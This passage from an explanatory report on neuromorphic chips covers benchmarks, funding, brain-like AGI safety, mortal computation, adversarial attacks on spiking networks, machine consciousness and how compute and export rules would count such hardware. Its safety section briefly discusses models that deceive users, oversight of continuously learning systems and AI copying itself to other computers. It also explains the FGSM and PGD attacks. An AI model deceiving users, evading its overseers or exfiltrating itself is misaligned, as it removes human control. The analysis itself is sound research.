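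The hardware lottery could explain part of this lack of evidence. Spiking networks are slow and need a lot of memory to train on GPUs, so few groups can run large experiments. But a university group could train spiking and conventional networks of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million parameters on the same text and compare how quickly their errors fall as the networks grow. Until someone shows that spiking networks improve faster with size, Hooker's argument justifies funding such experiments but gives little reason to expect spiking networks to outperform conventional ones. Many bad ideas also ran poorly on GPUs, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on other hardware.

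### Software and money

PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks, lets a developer describe a network in a few lines, then computes the gradients and runs the network on whatever GPU is available. Neuromorphic programmers have nothing as convenient, according to *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues. Each chip has its own basic operations and limits, so a program for one often has to be rewritten for another. The field also lacks standard tools for tuning large models and running them across many machines.

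Abreu and colleagues' work on Loihi 2 illustrates the labour of adapting a model to neuromorphic hardware. Their model repeatedly rescales each layer's signals by the square root of their average square, which takes one line in PyTorch. On Loihi 2, a neuron has access only to its own state and the messages it receives, so the researchers had to add neurons that collect the whole layer's signals and sum their squares. The chip also has no instruction for an inverse square root, so they adapted an old approximation to work with whole numbers.

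Neuromorphic hardware receives far less funding than GPUs. Modha reports in *About Me* that the IBM project that produced TrueNorth and NorthPole has received more than $225 million from the US Department of Defense since 2008. Patel and Singh put the data-centre spending of the five largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025. At that rate, the companies spent $225 million about every five hours, though much of the money went on buildings and equipment other than chips.

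Large accelerator makers can also afford to release chips more often and use newer manufacturing processes. According to Hooker's 2020 figures, developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The large accelerator makers now release a new chip roughly every year, while Intel has not replaced Loihi 2 since 2021. IBM's NorthPole uses a 12 nm process, while Nvidia's H100 uses a 4 nm one.

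Still, neuromorphic chips probably lack funding mainly because of their technical problems. Investors have backed several companies that make unusual AI chips, including Cerebras, Groq and Etched, but those chips run the networks that customers already have. A spiking chip that trained better models would very likely attract investors too. Kudithipudi and colleagues expect most users to stay with what they have until they see a clear advantage. Their review also cites a forecast that the neuromorphic chip market would reach $556.6 million by 2026, which looks far too high beside BrainChip's revenue of $1.2 million in the first half of that year.

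### What conventional chips have adopted

Conventional accelerators now have several features that once set neuromorphic chips apart. They use low-precision numbers, often with eight or four bits. Some GPUs can also skip zeros when two of every four weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions and does half the multiplications.

Language models have become sparse in a coarser way. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Mixtral, one of the models that Patel and Singh list, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token. Like a brain, it leaves most of its connections unused at any moment, but the parts it uses are dense blocks that a GPU handles well.

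Richter and colleagues explain that GPUs still handle irregular zeros inefficiently because their threads work in lockstep. If 32 threads each handle a different signal, and 90% of signals are zero at random, the group can skip a step only when all 32 signals are zero, which happens about 3% of the time. Batching also makes it harder to avoid fetching weights, because when one input doesn't need a weight, another usually does. With 64 inputs, the chance that none of them needs a particular weight is only about 0.1%. Irregular sparsity is therefore the clearest remaining advantage of event-driven chips, provided that useful networks can be that sparse.

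### NorthPole without spikes

NorthPole, from the team that made TrueNorth, still places memory near the processing units but no longer uses spikes. Modha told the journal PNAS in 2025 that the architecture's mathematical potential drove the design more than neuroscience did.

In 2023 his group reported the chip's results on images in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU from a comparable 12 nm process, and took 22 times less time to return a result. Appuswamy and colleagues later tested it on the 3-billion-parameter language model, which they spread over 16 cards:

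| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 |

IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency, comes from comparing NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. The advantage falls to about ninefold against an H100 serving 16 users and 2.2-fold against an L4 serving 64. The researchers could not measure the GPUs' power draw, so they assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every batch size. The GPUs also used 16-bit signals, while NorthPole used four-bit signals. The researchers attribute NorthPole's lead mainly to its fast on-chip memory and only secondarily to lower precision. Its speed advantage is clearer, since no GPU in the test came close to one millisecond per token.

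The lead does not carry over easily to larger models. According to Modha, a rack of 288 NorthPole cards produces about 500,000 tokens a second with the 3-billion-parameter model but only about 30,000 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model takes 84 cards instead of 16, so the rack holds three copies instead of 18. Each copy is also slower. It passes every token through about 81 stages, but its cards have only enough memory for 28 conversations of 2,048 tokens each, so nearly two-thirds of them must be idle at any moment during text generation. Doubling the conversation length halves the number of conversations that fit.

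DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 NorthPole cards. At four bits per weight, the model's weights take up about 60 GB, which would fit in the memory of a single H100. NorthPole also only does inference, and IBM still described the system as a research prototype in November 2025. Its designers aim it at businesses that want quick answers from fairly small models, a sensible market given these limits.

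### What the defenders say would change the picture

The review by Kudithipudi and colleagues makes the fullest recent case for large neuromorphic machines. Its 23 authors include people who built SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2, as well as researchers from Intel and Google DeepMind. They accept that engineers could find the same efficiencies without studying brains, but think copying evolution's solutions will be quicker.

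Some neuromorphic researchers hope for an "AlexNet moment", named after the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet needed only two GPUs, so they suggest that a neuromorphic breakthrough could also start on a small machine. But AlexNet was far more accurate than its rivals, whereas the best neuromorphic results mostly save energy at similar or lower accuracy.

Kudithipudi and colleagues also suggest that sparse networks might improve faster as they grow. That would give developers a strong reason to put up with unfamiliar chips and poor software, but the review includes no measurements to support the suggestion. A more modest possibility is that many small models, each trained for one job, will replace a single large one for some uses, which would make the memory limits much less serious.

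The review attributes part of the funding gap to a lack of proofs. Quantum computing attracted billions of dollars partly because Shor's algorithm showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers far faster than any known conventional method. Neuromorphic researchers can point to the brain as proof that efficient intelligence is possible, but this has persuaded investors less. Aimone, one of the 23, has worked out which programs could save more energy as they grow, though only for an ideal machine.

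Kudithipudi and colleagues propose software that non-experts can use, shared machines open to outsiders, and common benchmarks. They also want demonstrations aimed at whoever pays for the electricity, such as a company running a chatbot. They expected machines with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, but the largest known one, in Dresden, has room for about 5.3 billion.

One medium-term research question is how local learning rules could support machines that learn throughout their lives. Batching, which lets a GPU reuse each weight it fetches across many inputs, would give GPUs less of an advantage here than it does for most other neuromorphic goals. A device that adapts to its owner learns from one stream of experience, so a GPU would have few chances to reuse each weight.

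## Whether a brain-like chip makes an AI brain-like in ways that matter for safety

"Brain-like" can describe the hardware an AI runs on, the algorithm by which it learns, or the goals it pursues, and an AI can resemble a brain in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, a device that learns from one stream of experience throughout its operation sounds more like an animal than a chatbot does, but its goals might not resemble an animal's.

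In the pole-balancing program on Loihi 2, for example, the hardware was a spiking chip, the algorithm was Q-learning, and the goal came from a reward of 8 for every step that the pole stayed up. With a reward of −8, the same chip and learning rule would have produced a program that drops the pole as fast as it can. Nesbit and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a laptop with the original reward. The laptop and the chip succeeded at different rates, but both were learning to keep the pole up.

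A trained network can be moved from one kind of chip to another. Abreu and colleagues took a language model that already ran on GPUs and put it on Loihi 2, and in their tests rounding the model's numbers did not reduce its accuracy. If the GPU version tended to deceive its users, the Loihi version very probably would too. TrueNorth matches its software simulator exactly, so running a network on that chip gives it no motives or values that it wouldn't have when simulated on a laptop.

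The hardware may still influence AI design indirectly. Developers favour algorithms that their chips run well, so cheap neuromorphic chips might lead more of them to build systems that never stop learning.

### Brain-like algorithms and brain-like goals

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines it entirely by its algorithms. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), he counts an AI as brain-like if it can do what people do for the same underlying reasons, even if it has nothing resembling a spiking neuron. He says he doesn't really care whether such algorithms run on a GPU. In an older post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he saw no sign that neuromorphic hardware would matter for AGI.

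Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI does not need spiking hardware, because ordinary chips already simulate neurons. Some people think it will need such hardware because neurons are so efficient, but Byrnes replies that this efficiency is not a strict requirement. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, much less than a human worker.

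Byrnes thinks the goals of a brain-like AGI would come from its reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens as good or bad. On his account, the human cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards that make people want food, company or justice. A developer could copy the cortex's way of learning but write a completely different reward function. The resulting AI might be as capable as a person and indifferent to human welfare.

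He has some evidence for this. In rodents, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control aggression, and others control parenting. But as he acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, learning and motivation may be harder to separate than he thinks. Even so, software would determine the reward function.

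The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "neuromorphic" in a similar sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he describes neuromorphic AI as a program with elements borrowed from biology, which developers could write before they fully understood the brain. He compares this borrowing to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He would prefer that designers work out an AI mathematically from first principles, because they would be more likely to know what they were doing.

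According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom also worried that attempts at whole brain emulation (copying a particular person's brain into a computer) might produce neuromorphic AI first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) plots an AI's expected safety against its similarity to a brain as a J-shaped curve. As the AI becomes more like a brain, it first gets messier and harder to align with human values. Close to a full emulation, safety rises again because the copy inherits compassion and other human values.

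Eth's curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. Bostrom himself doubted that an emulation would reliably inherit good values, since people are often not very nice. He also objected that neuromorphic AI could succeed without much understanding. He made the same objection to brute-force methods, and it applies to today's large models, which come from training that nobody fully understands, so it is now a weaker reason to prefer them to neuromorphic AI. Neither Bostrom nor Eth gives any reason to think that a spiking chip would be more dangerous than a GPU running the same program.

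### Learning after the tests are over

A developer can test a network with fixed weights, record the weights, and check later that a device still has the same ones. On-chip learning changes the weights from the first update. If 1,000 devices each learn from their own surroundings, they soon become 1,000 different systems, and the developer has tested none of them in its current form.

The object-recognition system that Hajizada and colleagues built on Loihi 2 stores a new example when it makes a mistake. If an owner labelled a kitchen knife as a toy, the chip could store that label too, and no test before the sale would have found the problem. Byrnes raises a harder version of this problem in his new edition. Overseers of a brain-like AGI would have to keep pausing it to analyse what it now believed and wanted, and a competitor who never paused would overtake them.

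Byrnes offers no measurements of such drift, and today's on-chip learners are too simple to measure it in; the pole-balancing program learned only 144 numbers. Drift can also happen on a GPU, since software can keep updating a model indefinitely. Neuromorphic hardware would add to the problem mainly by making constant learning practical on devices that their developers rarely see.

On a digital chip, developers can take some fairly simple precautions. They can keep most of the network fixed and let only a small part learn, as Hajizada and colleagues did. They can also save the weights regularly, rerun their tests, and go back to the last good version if the system fails a test. If they test weekly, though, a harmful change could go unnoticed for up to a week, and the tests might miss it altogether.

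### Mortal computation

Going back to saved weights works only if they still produce the same behaviour. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) presents an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that this might not be true for some machines. Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy so that different machines can perform exactly the same computation. A machine that learns could instead use low-power analog circuits and learn to work with their individual quirks. Its weights would then suit only that machine, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

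Suppose a neuron is trained to fire every four steps. As in earlier examples, it keeps 0.9 of its state V at each step, but device mismatch has raised its threshold from 1 to 1.1. Training sets its input weight so that V gains 0.34 per step, reaching 1.17 at step 4. If this weight is copied to a second chip, where the same neuron has a threshold of 0.9, V reaches 0.92 at step 3 and the neuron fires every three steps. A network could contain millions of such differences, and training has compensated only for those on the first chip.

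Auditing would be much harder if an AI's behavior depended on the exact properties of its analog circuits. An auditor who had the weights but not those properties could not reliably predict what the machine would do. They would have to test the machine itself, and the results would not carry over to other machines of the same design. Restoring an earlier version would also be less reliable, because heat and ageing change analog circuits. If the weights were physical properties, such as the resistance of a memristor, each reading or rewriting would add some error too.

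Copying what a machine has learned would be hardest. A new machine would have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. If that took 100 hours per robot, preparing 10,000 robots would take a million machine-hours, whereas digital weights can be copied as a file. Digital copies can also learn from different data and combine what they have learned by averaging their weight changes.

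A mortal system would be safer in some ways because it is hard to copy. It could not send itself to another computer, and a thief could not download it. It could still teach a successor, but that would take time and might be easier to notice.

*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes tying a program to its hardware as a trade-off that saves substantial energy but gives up the ability to run the same program on millions of devices. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) treat inseparable hardware and software as a foundation for imitating natural intelligence. Hinton, by contrast, thinks large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, because they can share what they learn and because backpropagation scales better than any known method for analog hardware.

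Little of this applies to existing neuromorphic chips. TrueNorth, Loihi, SpiNNaker and Darwin3 are digital, so anyone with access to their weights can copy them exactly. BrainScaleS-2 is closer to a mortal system because its neurons are analog, but it stores its weights digitally, and its operators calibrate each chip to behave as much like the others as possible. A fully mortal system would not be calibrated this way, and no company appears to sell one for general AI.

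### Are spikes easier to interpret?

Researchers usually record the activity of a network's units to find out what it is computing. Spiking networks might make this easier, because few neurons are active at once and every spike has a definite sender and time. But the timing of spikes can matter as much as their number. The coincidence detector described earlier fires if the second spike arrives one step after the first, but not if it arrives two steps after. A researcher who only counted the incoming spikes would see no difference between the two cases. The researcher would also need to know each neuron's V, which affects what happens next even while the neuron is silent.

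Some neuromorphic systems don't have this complication. TrueNorth's image networks carried nothing over from one tick to the next, and Loihi 2's graded spikes can represent the same numbers as a conventional network's signals. Methods for interpreting conventional networks should work on these systems with few changes.

The chip itself mainly affects how well researchers can observe and repeat a computation. They can replay a TrueNorth network in the chip's simulator and inspect every neuron at every time step. Two runs on SpiNNaker2 may differ slightly, and analog noise makes an exact replay on BrainScaleS impossible.

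A useful test of these arguments about what ought to be easier or harder would be to hide the same flaw in a spiking and a conventional network of equal accuracy, and measure how often researchers found it in each. The result would not settle Byrnes's concern that, even if people could understand any single concept in a brain-like AGI, it might have millions of concepts that keep changing.

### Resistance to adversarial inputs

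There is much more data on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The simplest common attack, FGSM, changes every pixel x of an image to

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

Here g is the slope of the network's error with respect to that pixel, and ε is the size of the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. Each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error. A stronger attack, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slope each time.

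Spiking networks can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause errors. A change that doesn't push a neuron's voltage, V, across the threshold has no immediate effect on the output, but if V is already 0.99 and the threshold is 1, an increase of 0.01 is enough to cause a spike. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an undefended network classified only 5.92% of images correctly under an attack called FGSM. The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, so guessing would score 1%. The study's defence, which reduced the number of neurons close to the threshold by 40%, made the network considerably more robust.

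A spiking network can score well under such attacks without being robust. FGSM and PGD need a gradient, which spikes don't usefully provide, so the attacker has to use a surrogate. The surrogate gradient can be zero for a neuron far from its threshold, even when a suitable change to the image would make that neuron fire. The attack can therefore miss changes that would fool the network.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found misleading gradients of this general kind in networks trained with local rules. It proposes attacking the original network with gradients calculated on a substitute network. Standard tests had overstated the original networks' robustness.

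Researchers have a checklist for detecting misleading gradients. PGD should do more damage than FGSM, an attacker who knows the network's weights should do better than one who doesn't, and large enough changes to the input should defeat any network. The defence in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) passes these checks. Its accuracy falls sharply as the changes grow and reaches 0% in several settings, which suggests the test is sound but also shows the limits of the defence. *MPD-SGR* (2025) likewise found no misleading gradients in its networks, whose accuracy fell more slowly than the baseline's under stronger attacks.

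There is good evidence that defences can make spiking networks more robust to attack, but spikes alone do not reliably protect them. Most of these comparisons are between spiking networks. To show that the spikes themselves help, researchers would have to compare spiking networks with equally accurate conventional ones and attack both as effectively as possible. Any advantage would come from the network rather than the chip, since a GPU can run the same spiking network.

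### Consciousness and moral status

An AI that felt nothing could still cause a catastrophe, and Byrnes leaves consciousness out of his definition of brain-like AGI. Consciousness matters because people might have moral duties to a machine that could suffer. On some theories, whether a machine is conscious depends on its hardware.

Giulio Tononi created integrated information theory, which Tononi and Koch (2014) explain in *Consciousness*. They start from features that they consider self-evident in every experience, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another in a way that does not reduce to what the parts do separately. The theory measures this with a number, Φ.

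Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's state at every step. Cutting the connections between them would stop each switch from affecting the other's next state, so the whole has causal powers that the halves lack, and Φ is above zero. If each switch copied only itself, there would be no connection between them to cut, and Φ would be zero. In a larger system, Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference. A network in which signals only move forward also has a Φ of zero, however intelligent its behaviour.

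The theory's best argument against conscious simulations is an analogy with gravity. A computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space around the computer, because the simulated mass is not real mass. Tononi and Koch think the causal powers of a simulated brain are unreal in the same way. In their view, only the computer's own circuitry counts, and they suspect that it breaks up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) examined a small example. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the causal structure of a standard computer differed fundamentally from that of the simple system it was simulating.

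Koch concludes in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* that human-level consciousness in a machine requires neuromorphic architecture. But most current neuromorphic chips probably don't have the architecture his argument requires. A TrueNorth core uses one circuit to update 256 neurons in turn, and their spikes share routers. The neurons on the programmer's diagram are not separate physical circuits, so the theory Koch relies on would apply to the chip much as it does to any other digital computer. BrainScaleS, with a separate circuit for each neuron, is a better candidate, although its spikes also travel as digital messages.

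Some evidence from people supports the theory. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is widespread and complex in someone who is awake, but local or uniform in someone who is in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. But a perfect simulation of a brain would produce the same patterns in its simulated recordings, so these experiments cannot test what the theory implies about computers.

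The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory gives absurd answers in other cases. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he points out that by its measure a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would apparently be far more conscious than a person. Tononi responded with a 14-page defence of "the conscious grid". Someone who finds the theory's axioms convincing may accept such a result, but most people will see it as a good reason to doubt the theory.

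Functionalists think that a mind depends on what its parts do, whatever they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and by the end the whole brain is silicon. If the person's experiences disappeared along the way, they either vanished suddenly when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded gradually while the person kept sincerely describing vivid colours. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon brain is conscious. Benitez and colleagues (2024) think that progress in neuromorphic engineering strengthens the argument because it makes such replacement parts less fanciful.

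A supporter of integrated information theory could accept this conclusion for a brain made of separate chips wired like neurons. The disagreement begins when the surgeons replace all those chips with one computer that calculates what each would have done. Functionalists think the experiences continue. Their opponents answer that the person's reports don't prove this, because a system can say it is conscious when it isn't. One difficulty with this answer is that scientists studying consciousness in people rely heavily on such reports.

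**Biological naturalism.** Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He would therefore question even the first replacement of a neuron with a chip. A neuron's signalling is tied to its metabolism and to how it keeps itself alive, so a chip that copied only its spikes might omit what consciousness depends on.

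Functionalists can reasonably reply that if metabolism matters only because it affects the neuron's signals, a sufficiently detailed chip could reproduce those effects. If it matters in some other way, losing it would change nothing that the person said or did, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out that it mattered. Seth considers artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. Spiking chips make AI slightly more like a brain but no more like a living thing, since no chip maintains or repairs its own body as a cell does.

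Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician and philosopher, has tried to turn functionalism against conscious software. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, reasons as follows:

1. If functionalism is true, every creature that feels pain performs some particular computation.
2. Some animals feel pain but cannot run computer programs.
3. Anything that performs the computation in a program must be able to carry out the basic instructions from which the program is built.
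4. These animals cannot carry out such instructions, so the computation for pain is not a program. It must be a mortal computation.

The third step is the doubtful one. A doorbell circuit and a computer program can both ring a bell when someone presses a button, although the doorbell cannot run programs. A functionalist who counts these as the same computation can reject the proof. Kleiner also concedes that ordinary programs might be able to realise a mortal computation, in which case they could be conscious.

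In a second argument, Kleiner and a co-author assume that consciousness makes a difference to how a system's state changes over time. They argue that it cannot make such a difference in processors, because chipmakers design and test them to prevent any departure from the specified computation. If this rules out consciousness on GPUs, it also rules it out on Loihi and TrueNorth, which are digital chips with specified behaviour of their own. The argument might not apply to analog hardware. But a functionalist can answer that consciousness affects the system through the computation itself, without causing departures from it.

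No experiment has settled any of these disputes, and the arguments over machines rest on thought experiments and contested definitions. Integrated information theory comes closest to offering a measurement, Φ, but Tononi and Koch admit that nobody can calculate it exactly for a realistic system. They also accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory would have a trace of experience. Confirming that a machine's Φ is above zero would therefore do little to settle how people should treat it, because they would also need to know whether it could feel anything good or bad.

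## How rules on computing power would count neuromorphic machines

Governments regulate AI partly through the chips and computing power it needs, an approach called compute governance. Rules for AI developers count the total arithmetic used to train a model, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations). Export rules measure how fast a chip can calculate. Both kinds of rules suit GPUs, but they become ambiguous for a machine that skips unnecessary calculations, adds small whole numbers or learns continuously.

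### Thresholds for training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Developers can contest this presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate other models as posing a systemic risk. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (Paul Weiss) lists the number of parameters and the size of the data set among the Commission's criteria.

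The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that a model above this figure normally qualifies if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model does not qualify if it can only do a narrow job well, such as transcribing speech. Most networks on commercial neuromorphic chips are similarly narrow.

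California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes integer and floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on estimating training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

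FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

The other method calculates from the size of the network and its data, for example by counting six operations per parameter per token. One of the Commission's examples, reproduced by PPC Land, is a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 490 trillion FLOP a second for each GPU, roughly half its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

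### What counts as an operation

Developers train most spiking networks on GPUs, so their training compute can be counted in the usual way. For example, the usual rule gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for turning a Qwen model into the 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain. Its developers estimate that this was 2% of what a comparable model needs from scratch, which would put training from scratch at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

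Under EU rules, when a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the original's compute counts too, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Another company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Converting a model to spikes, at 2% of the original compute, would fall well below that threshold.

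Training on the neuromorphic chip itself is much harder to count. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one "involving floating-point numbers", but Loihi 2's neuromorphic cores work with whole numbers. Read literally, the Act would count their share of a training run as zero FLOP, a problem that California's wording avoids.

Even if whole-number operations are included, the value of a synaptic operation varies: it counts as one operation for an on/off spike and two for a graded one. This difference could change a total by a factor of two, but skipping work could change it far more. For a network with 100 billion connections and 20 trillion training tokens, the six-operation rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If only 10% of the units send a signal for each token, and the chip skips the rest in every stage of training, it performs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,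 which is well below the threshold.

Counting only the operations performed seems the better choice. Developers already do this for mixture-of-experts models, counting only the parameters each token uses. But *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that complex architectures make compute harder to estimate, and it calls for standard methods. Spiking networks are particularly difficult because their activity varies from one input to the next, so someone has to record it throughout training.

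Operations are harder to count in analog circuits. BrainScaleS-2's neurons perform no separate operations. One could count the operations a digital computer would need to simulate them, but the answer depends on the chosen time step. Simulating the chip's 512 neurons at its own speed takes about 5 billion neuron updates a second with steps equivalent to 0.1 milliseconds in a real brain, and 50 billion with steps of 0.01 milliseconds. Memristor arrays are easier, since each memristor can count as one multiply-accumulate.

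### When training never ends

A total for training compute also needs an end point. The AI Act's preamble describes training compute as what developers use to improve a model before deployment, so it is unclear whether learning after deployment counts.

Suppose a company trains a robot's model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and each robot then uses 100 trillion operations a second to learn. One robot would take more than 300 years to perform the 10²⁴ operations needed to reach the threshold. If 10,000 robots pooled what they learned, they would reach it in about 12 days. Regulators would have to decide whether this was one model or 10,000, and whether the company should keep counting the robots' computation after selling them.

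Rules on computing power would have to separate learning from use. In ordinary training, the forward and backward passes both count. On a chip that learns continuously, the same spikes produce a robot's next movement and change the chip's weights. Counting every spike would treat all of the chip's operation as training, but counting only the weight changes would leave out most of the computation that made the learning possible.

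### How export rules measure a chip

US export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of 2 in the formula makes TPP equal to trillions of operations per second times bit length. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The rules use the chip's theoretical maximum rate, which is assumed to be the highest rate the manufacturer advertises.

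Federal Register (2025) gives a chip that works at several bit lengths the highest of its TPP values. If the chip handles both sparse and dense matrices, the dense figure applies. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, excluding any area made with older, flat transistors.

PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the TPP limits in the main entry, 3A090, as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. They combine with density as follows:

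| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Below 4,800, the limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. The entry explicitly includes neural processors and in-memory processors, so being neuromorphic does not exempt a chip. But the entry covers only chips with digital processing units, and an analog circuit has no bit length to put into the formula.

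### Hala Point by the formula

Intel rates Hala Point at 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 17.4 trillion for each of its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives each chip a TPP of about 139, one thirty-fifth of the main threshold. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Even 139 is probably too high, since Intel's figure almost certainly counts operations that the chips skip. At 380 trillion synapses a second for the whole machine, each chip performs about 0.33 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, which gives a TPP of 5.3. The rules use the manufacturer's highest claim, but they also exclude gains from sparsity, which favours the lower number.

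The choice between the two figures makes no difference to Loihi 2's status under 3A090, but it could matter for a larger chip. Loihi 2 has an area of 31 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 4.5 by Intel's figure and 0.17 by the lower one. By Intel's figure, a data-centre chip with the same design and 12 times the area would have a TPP of about 1,670 and a density of 4.5, so exporting it to some countries would require a licence. By the lower figure, its TPP would be 63.

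The choice of counting method might already matter for 3A991.p, a minor entry with much lighter restrictions than 3A090. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes 3A991.p as covering chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. Loihi 2 exceeds that threshold according to Intel's figure, but the lower count gives only 0.66 trillion.

NorthPole comes closer to the main limits because it does dense arithmetic. It performs about 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 1,600. Its area is about 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2, which is too low for a chip with that TPP to fall under 3A090.

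An older measure for whole computers, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, so Loihi 2's neuromorphic cores score zero. Intel says Hala Point also has over 2,300 conventional x86 processors for supporting tasks, so the machine as a whole might score slightly above zero.

### Memory and data centres

In January 2026 the US began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under Federal Register (2026), a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its bandwidth to external memory (DRAM) is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Hala Point's memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes a second, or about 13,900 gigabytes a second per chip, more than twice the limit. But Loihi 2 keeps its weights on the chip, so the bandwidth used to read them doesn't count, and the limit leaves out one of the main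 strengths of neuromorphic hardware.

The newest rule, from November 19, 2026, concerns remote access. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

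By Intel's figure, 75 Hala Points would also reach a combined TPP of 12 million, but they would not trigger the rule because it covers only items already under 3A090 or a related entry. A data centre could therefore install any number of Loihi 2 chips without reaching the threshold. A single chip that could do 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second would have a TPP of 16,000 and would clearly need a licence, but if a thousand small chips shared the same work, each would have a TPP of 16.

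The same rule formally removed 4E091, the export list's entry for the weights of some AI models. It also limits how certain chip designers can overcome a presumption that their advanced chips belong in 3A090, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A small neuromorphic company in an affected country could therefore face this presumption even if its chip had a very low TPP.

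### The entry for "neural computers"

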